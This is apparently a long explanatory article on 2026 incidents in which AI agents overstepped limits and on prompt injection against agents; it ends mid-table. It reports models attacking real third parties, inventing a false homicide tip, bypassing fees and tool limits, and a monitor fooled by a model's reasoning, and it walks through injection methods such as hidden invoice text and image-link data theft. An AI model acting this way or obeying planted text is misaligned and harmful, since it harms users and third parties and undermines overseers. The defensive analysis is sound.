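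The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence that way. Unlike Mythos 5, the research model admitted at least some bias whenever researchers challenged it.

The model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the company was real, it always stopped.

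The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. The model tried to stop seven more times, but between attempts it looked for other machines and broke into a third party's system. Anthropic considers this case less worrying because the model repeatedly tried to give up.

Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal beyond the exercise in any of the four incidents. This distinguishes them from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against its user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model.

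### Checks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic assessed its own models and used language models to grade many of the results. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate with access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

In its account of the September findings, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blamed the environment rather than the model: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." That describes how the incidents began, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 kept going in edited runs after acknowledging that its target might be real.

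AISI's investigation of its own incident, published on 23 October, found a similar problem without the false briefing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the shortened text that the harness had produced when the context window filled up just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the consequences.

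After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the text also included a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough. The fading effect of reminders may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result and followed the model for a few turns, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work and allowed up to 50 turns.

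The investigators also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that someone had planted it as a target, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was circular: the exercise must have a solution, this was the only route the model had found, so the route must be allowed. Every invalid argument favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning because random mistakes would sometimes have favoured stopping.

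Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their reports are not fully independent. AISI has agreed to give METR its transcripts.

### Are newer models better?

Both organisations compared models by building new simulations of the incidents rather than rerunning the originals. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. AISI counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

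| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in both tests. The other models' figures depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's measure is broader, and its simulator tried to provoke bad behaviour, so 82% is not the chance that the July incident would happen again. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly this time, that the environment or the people in it were fake.

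AISI also tested OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The low scores of newer Claude models have a similar weakness. These models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. AISI could not tell whether they had become more careful or better at recognizing tests. If the second explanation is right, a low score in a simulation is weak evidence of what the model would do with a live bank connection.

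### The October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour, which the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. It divides the cases into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
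- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal effects.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none. The form went to the police, whose system marked it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website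 received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October and that they called the delay unacceptable. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step.

Haiku's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Office agents also make mistakes when a limit is left unstated. The omission helps to explain why the model pressed the submit button, but it hardly excuses inventing a witness statement in a murder case.

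Misunderstanding explains the last two categories less well, because a model that works around a fee or a limit on its own tool has already run into the restriction. The PocketOS agent similarly responded to a login problem by looking for another token.

### What each explanation calls for

If the briefing was false, the remedy is to tell the agent truthfully which systems are live, which it may touch, and how to stop. Anthropic said in July that a clear statement of what was in bounds would probably have prevented the incidents, and the results for Opus 4.7 support this. It can also help to let the agent quit. When researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. For Mythos 5, a truthful briefing at the start would probably not have been enough, and the harness would have to repeat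 the limits shortly before risky actions.

A second model may be able to correct for biased reading by checking important assumptions without seeing the first model's argument for them. Copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence much better when they saw it in isolation, and Anthropic's tests of its own monitors also support this approach. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. A company may therefore need to check transcripts both with and without the reasoning.

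Developers can also try to train the bias away, though they disagree about what causes it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training does not simply reward bias. Anthropic has the training data, which AISI lacked, but it has not found a definite cause either.

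Correcting indifference to harm takes more specific training, which rewards a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had early exercises like this when it trained Mythos 5. It made one version of the model with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. The improvement was only partial, and the score measures biased reasoning more directly than indifference.

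Faulty containment calls for technical barriers that work regardless of what the model concludes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made after the July incidents, including monitors that now halt a run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused some training and testing. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access.

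Containment is the most urgent of these remedies because it can be put in place without knowing what the model believed. In the accounts trial, the company should use bank credentials that cannot move real money, and check this before the agent starts. Containment can still have flaws, as OpenAI's incident showed, and an agent that has to make real payments cannot be fully contained.

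## Why can text written by a stranger redirect an agent?

In the incidents of summer 2026, no outsider was trying to mislead the agents. An accounts agent is more exposed to such attempts because anyone who knows its email address can send it text. A fraudster could send an invoice containing a request to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent might carry it out as if the manager had asked.

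This is prompt injection, and it is possible because the model has to infer which parts of its context window to obey.

### Why labels are not a boundary

The harness labels each message with its role, but the labels are also part of the text and influence the model alongside everything else, including how a sentence is worded and where it appears. If a line in an invoice is phrased as an order, or formatted like a message from the company's own software, the model may respond as it would to a real order.

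Developers train models to give less weight to text from outsiders. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, writes that in April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed teaching models to rank the developer's rules above the user's request, and both above anyone else's text. Rijo describes this ranking as a preference rather than a strict separation. Such training can make a model much less likely to obey a stranger, but it cannot guarantee that the model will refuse.

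An attacker may need very little access. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker only had to transfer €0.02 to the target and write instructions in the payment's description field. When the target asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software fetched the description with the other records. The assistant could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

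### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a company's website has a box for searching suppliers by name. The website pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, a language for controlling databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, perhaps making it delete the supplier table.

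Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the name separately as the value for that gap. The database never treats the value as part of the command, so it looks for a supplier of that name even if the "name" is valid SQL.

Language models have no strict separation between instructions and data, because both reach them together in ordinary language. A developer can put an email in quotation marks or add a warning, but the model still has to interpret the marks and the warning.

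The comparison also fails because an agent must interpret what it reads and act on it to be useful, whereas a database can look up a supplier's name without understanding it. Better labels would not change this. An invoice should affect how much the accounts agent pays and when, and the agent may reasonably follow a supplier's request to quote a reference number. The manager might also tell it to follow the steps in an attached document, which would make that document a source of instructions. This makes it hard to decide in advance which outside text should influence the agent, and how much.

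### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model through its normal interface. For example, an attacker might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and reveal its standing instructions. Kim and colleagues also include cases where an attacker slips text into a request that an honest user then submits.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text where the agent will read it while working for someone else, as with the fraudster's invoice. The user has done nothing unusual and may never see the planted text.

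Some security companies use "direct" and "indirect" differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for injection meant to make an agent do something, and "indirect" for injection meant to get a malicious email past a security filter. Both would usually be called indirect, since both arrive in an email.

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon, and is usually done by the user. A prompt injection may contain an ordinary request, but the person making it has no right to do so. The accounts agent is allowed to update bank details when the manager asks, so training it to refuse dangerous requests would not necessarily stop it from following an injected request to do the same. The two can overlap, as when someone uses a direct injection to get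 around a chatbot's content rules.

Rijo traces the discovery to Preamble, a company that privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it "command injection". That September the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly showed that a model told to translate a text would instead obey a line in it telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and five colleagues described the indirect form, showing that an attacker could compromise an application without using it.

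### A changed bank account, step by step

Suppose the company also lets the accounts agent edit the supplier file. A fraudster sends an invoice for £3,200 in the name of the company's stationery supplier. In the attached PDF, the fraudster has written a passage in white type on a white background, telling any software that handles the invoice to replace the supplier's bank details with those on the invoice and to leave the change out of its report.

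Truong-Le and colleagues divide attacks on agents into stages, from planting the text to recovering from the damage. In the accounts department, the attack would take six steps and could fail at any of them:

1. The email reaches the agent's mailbox. A spam filter might reject it, or software might remove invisible text before the model reads it.
2. The agent opens the email, because the manager has asked it to pay the week's invoices. The company could restrict it to known senders, although this would not help if the fraudster had taken over the supplier's real email account.
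3. The model interprets the passage. It may follow the request, ignore it or warn the manager.
4. The agent calls the tool that edits the supplier file. The call fails if the agent has permission only to read the file, and waits if a person must approve new bank details.
5. The agent pays £3,200 into the new account. The amount is below the £5,000 limit, so nobody at the company has to approve it. The bank might still stop the payment if the account holder's name does not match the supplier's.
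6. The agent tells the manager that it has paid the week's invoices and does not mention the new bank details. The manager could still find out if the supplier file's own software sends an alert whenever bank details change.

The third step depends on the model's judgement. At each of the other steps, the company or its bank can add a check that works regardless of what is written in the invoice.

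If the attack succeeds, someone has to recover the £3,200, restore the old account details in the supplier file, and look for other payments to the fraudster's account. Until the file is corrected, the agent will send the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice to the fraudster too.

### The confused deputy

The fraudster has no access to the company's bank account or supplier file, but the agent does. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

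Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with the case of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory that also held billing records. A user who did not have permission to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The system had checked whether the compiler could write there, but not whether the user could.

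The trade magazine Intelligent CIO Europe applies the term to AI agents that have high-level access and carry out unauthorised tasks for someone with less access. In the accounts example, the supplier file's software checks that the agent may edit the file, and the bank checks that the agent's credentials are valid. Both checks pass, but neither shows that the request came from a stranger.

An agent can also be a confused deputy without any planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw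 critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because it would then read their data silently.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to find the private data and send it to them.

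Stolen data may leave through a feature that doesn't look like a way to send it. Rijo describes how an agent can write stolen data into the address of an image link in its reply. When the user's software loads the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. Removing the agent's ability to send email would not block this route.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. A single email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking anything. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

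The accounts agent has all three features, since it holds company records, reads email from strangers and can reply to them. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of data theft. It might not prevent the £3,200 payment, because the fraudster wants the company's money and doesn't need to see its data. The fraud requires only that the agent read untrusted text and have the authority to change bank details and make payments. A company that checks its agents against the trifecta should also ask what each agent can change.

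### How the final answer can hide an attack

Users usually read only an agent's last message and little else. The model writes that message from the same context window that contains the planted text, so the text can influence what the agent tells the user as well as what it does.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which concealing the attack from the user was part of the task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

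In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the final reply did not reveal it. The 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, including some against each of the 13 models.

The competition made the attackers' job easier than usual because they could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to cause. The results, which come from 2025 models, show that attacks can be concealed, but not how often this happens to real users.

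Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, where the harmful action would appear, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. Sometimes the user also has no reason to check them. Rijo describes a result from StakeBench, a June 2026 test of shopping agents, in which the attack put a competing seller at a disadvantage while the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation.

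### Where the text can come from

Attackers can hide text on a web page by positioning it off-screen or by placing it in HTML comments and metadata that browsers do not display. They can also post text in parts of a legitimate site that outsiders write, such as product reviews.

Attackers can hide text in email in similar ways, and they can choose who receives it. One method uses Unicode tag characters, which are invisible and correspond one-to-one to ordinary letters, so a model may be able to read a message that a person can't see. These characters also have a legitimate use in the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft (2026) found that those flags set off a simple filter for hidden text.

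Coding agents read material that strangers contribute to a project. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker could hide instructions in a GitHub issue (a problem report). Jules, Google's coding agent, might then add a backdoor to the software or run the attacker's commands.

Attackers can also redirect an agent through error reports. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects reports when software crashes. Websites publish the key for submitting these reports, so anyone can send a false one. When a developer asks an agent to fix the latest errors, the agent receives a report with the attacker's commands formatted like Sentry's own advice, and runs them with the developer's full privileges. Tenet Security, which devised the attack, found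 2,388 organisations exposed to it. Agents ran the commands even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

An agent that works from screenshots can also pick up instructions from an image. The browser company Brave showed that text in a screenshot can reach an agent without the agent reading the page's code. Filters that search only for suspicious text would miss these instructions. In the StakeBench test, researchers changed only one product's picture, and the share of the time agents chose that product rose from 10% to 76.67%.

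Planted text can also reach an agent through its saved memory, the descriptions of its tools or messages from other agents.

### What has been found in real use

Much of the evidence comes from researchers attacking systems to show that they are vulnerable, as in the Bunq, Jules, Sentry and Claude for Chrome cases. EchoLeak is another example, although Rijo calls it a "casualty". Researchers reported it to Microsoft, which said that no customers had been affected. Tenet tested its Sentry attack against more than 100 real targets, with an 85% success rate. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, but it does not show that criminals were using the attack.

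Security companies have also found malicious text written by real attackers. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported harmful prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails in July 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, with hidden text telling an AI scanner to classify the email as "benign".

For some time, most of these attacks seem to have aimed only to fool AI security tools. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote that such attempts made up almost all the injections that Sublime Security was seeing. Some contained no commands. In one email the company examined, the attacker had added hidden text copied from a genuine newsletter to make the message look harmless to a filter. These attacks help a fraudulent email reach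 a person, who then has to fall for it.

Attackers also began to target agents that can take actions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site was disguised as software documentation. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them.

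The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and carried instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted it as legitimate, but no model did when it could compare the fake with the genuine site.

Two findings from October 2026 closely resemble the accounts example. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email, found by Barracuda, that contained a hidden request for an AI assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task told the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The attack used the assistant to persuade a person, who would then make the payment.

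The other campaign targeted agents that can forward email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October Sublime Security saw fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mainly to financial controllers in the name of their own company's founder or chief executive. The emails contained an instruction, in invisible characters, for any agent reading them to forward them, with the invoice, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company, so the invoice might have appeared to come from a colleague. When Sublime tested several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary and some recognised the attack.

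None of these reports identifies anyone who lost money, and Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. Ordinary fraud is still on a far larger scale. Microsoft (2026) described a single campaign of more than a million emails, without injection, in which someone posing as a chief executive asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Hidden characters do not prove that an email contains an injection. In February 2026, Microsoft recorded a sharp rise in matches when searching email for concealed prompts, but the messages turned out to be ordinary phishing that used the characters to get past filters.

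Confirmed victims are harder to find. Kim and colleagues list data theft from private GitHub repositories among recent incidents, but the best-known such case, which Invariant Labs published in May 2025, was a demonstration on repositories the researchers had set up themselves.

One attack that reached real users involved Cline, a coding agent. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a bug report could take over the AI model that sorted Cline's reports, and could eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential, apparently obtained by this route, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

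There may be other victims who do not know what happened. A company that pays £3,200 into the wrong account will probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud. To discover that planted text had redirected its agent, someone would need the original email, including its hidden text, and a log of what the model read before it changed the bank details.

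## How often do injected instructions succeed today?

There is no reliable count of how often planted text redirects agents in real use, so the available figures come from tests. By autumn 2026, the most resistant models in one leading benchmark obeyed fewer than 1% of planted instructions on a single attempt. Other tests of models from the same year give figures from 2% to more than 90%. Some models resist much better than others, but the tests also differ, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

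### What the figure depends on

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their aim. The two measures can differ greatly. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, so the success rate by scenario was 35%.

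The number and quality of the attempts matter too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the competition's 0.5%, probably because the competition counted every participant's failed experiments.

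The type of agent can make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed when the agent was writing code. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Attackers also do better when they know more about the agent. A fraudster who knows that the accounts agent can edit the supplier file will write a more effective instruction than one who has to guess. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can revise the text and try again. Many tests replay a fixed list of attacks instead of using adaptive ones like this.

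### The March 2026 competition

In a three-week competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues in March 2026, participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping software (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

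Because most scenarios also required concealment, these rates understate how often agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply passed the concealment check in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. For irreversible payments, the rate of harmful actions is the relevant figure, because the money is lost even if the agent reports the fraud afterwards.

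Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. Participants had unusually good information about their targets, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off any filters. However, the average includes many weak attempts, so it may not be an upper bound for skilled attackers. Small differences between models mean little, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

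The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. These succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were the most reusable, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

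### Results for Claude Opus 5

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes the following results.

| Test | Who ran it | Model and safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
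| Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol, as publicly available | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Browser use | Anthropic | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Browser use | Anthropic | Opus 5, strongest safeguards | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |

Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. Its 1,130 attacks, spread across 28 scenarios, were chosen because they had worked on several models. On this test, an attacker with 15 attempts against Opus 5 was less likely to succeed than an attacker with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol.

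For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers and had software check whether each one worked. All the browser results in the table are for the version of Opus 5 that reasons in writing before it acts. Customers cannot use the setup in the row without safeguards, because Anthropic always runs some protection in the product it tested. The strongest setting checks both what the agent reads and what it tries to do.

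Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, as many as 2.3% of those situations could be vulnerable (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The scenarios were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

This was a large improvement over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, which without safeguards had failed in 81 of the 129 scenarios. More capable models are not always more resistant to attack. Claude Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, but it failed in 71 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only nine.

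### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt tells us nothing about the next. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 37.6% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported figures are lower, at 2.0% and 20.0%, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios, where further successes don't raise the total, but keep failing in the hard ones.

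Anthropic's test of computer use is an extreme example of vulnerability varying between scenarios. Across 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800. Anthropic reports that every success came from the same scenario. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, a 0.54% success rate would typically have produced at least one success in about nine of them (66%).

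If each scenario *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ, the overall success rate after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. When the scenarios differ and there is more than one attempt, this is lower than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the average of the *p*ᵢ. For Opus 4.5, which had a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula with the average *p* predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

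This is only partly reassuring for a company. In the one computer-use scenario where the agent failed, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success. A company cannot tell from the average whether its own accounts agent resembles the agent in that scenario or in the 13 where it resisted the attacks.

A fraudster can also try many targets, because extra emails cost almost nothing to send. If the fraudster sends the £3,200 invoice to 1,000 companies, and each company's agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying the hidden text, two companies will pay on average, for a total of £6,400. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent.

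### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test is easy to repeat and runs the same attacks against every model, but it goes out of date. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI likewise said in *GPT-Red* (2026), an article about its automated attacker, that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. A nearly perfect score shows that a model resists the attacks in the test, but it is weaker evidence that the model will resist new ones.

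The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.3% within 15 attempts on the coding scenarios in Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its earlier attempts. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, succeeding in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. Anthropic's safeguard against injected text reduced these figures to 2.05% and 18 scenarios.

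Part of the difference comes from the larger number of attempts. The agent also passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's products do when a filter suspects a request concerns hacking or biology. But a company that saw only the 0.3% figure would badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

Even Shade was not fully adaptive in this test, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. In September, Anthropic said that the attacks in its browser test had similarly been developed against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise on the newest model might do better. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios. It reports that a researcher's targeted attack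 then worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

Real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it, and each failure gives the target a chance to notice. Adaptive tests are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for predicting how many real attacks will succeed.

The same model can also score differently from one test to the next. When Gray Swan enlarged its benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. In Shade's coding test, Opus 5 failed in 13 scenarios in July and 27 in September. The September test included the switch to older models, which may explain the increase.

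### Why shopping agents did much worse

Attacks succeeded much more often in StakeBench, the June 2026 test of shopping agents. For *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 264 attacks for a simulated online store. They ran each attack three times on four agents, which paired each of two harnesses (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with each of two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

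Most of the attacks were indirect, meaning that the planted text appeared only in places an ordinary reviewer or seller could edit, such as reviews and product descriptions. Even so, these attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent. When the attacker could change the user's own request, the success rate was 76.85% to 92.28%.

The models are older than those in the 2026 system cards, which explains some of the gap. Age cannot explain all of it, because results for GPT-5 also differ widely between tests. GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts in the March competition, but attacks on the two GPT-5 agents in StakeBench succeeded in 42% and 53% of runs.

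One likely reason is how the attacks were selected. Wang and colleagues tested a larger collection on other models and discarded many attacks that were implausible, repetitive or hard to score, while the competition's average includes whatever participants tried.

StakeBench also includes harmful actions that closely resemble the user's request. When planted text promoted a different product of the same type the user wanted, agents bought it in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the product was of another type, the figures fell to 31% and 28%. Harmful actions in the competition were also related to the agent's task, but they were always clearly against the user's interests. A shopping agent is supposed to consider reviews, so some StakeBench successes may be closer to being fooled by a fake review than to following an injected instruction. The accounts agent has a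 similar weakness, because new bank details on an invoice look routine.

The success rate also depends on the harness. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 26.9 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only 0.9 in BrowserUse, which supports Liu's advice to test the model and harness together. Wang and colleagues tested no added defences, so their results do not show how a well-protected shopping agent would behave.

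Some agents seemed to resist attacks only because they were not capable enough to reach the planted text. In one set of attacks, BrowserUse agents bought the attacker's product in 70.8% of runs when they started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when they started at the planted text, apparently because fewer failed before reaching it. A more capable agent would reach the text more often, although newer models are also more likely to ignore it.

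### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark. *FrontierBreach*, a separate test by the security company PromptArmor, covers several models released later. PromptArmor based its scenarios on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adapted attacks its researchers had found in real systems. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had several attempts.

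| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | PromptArmor, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
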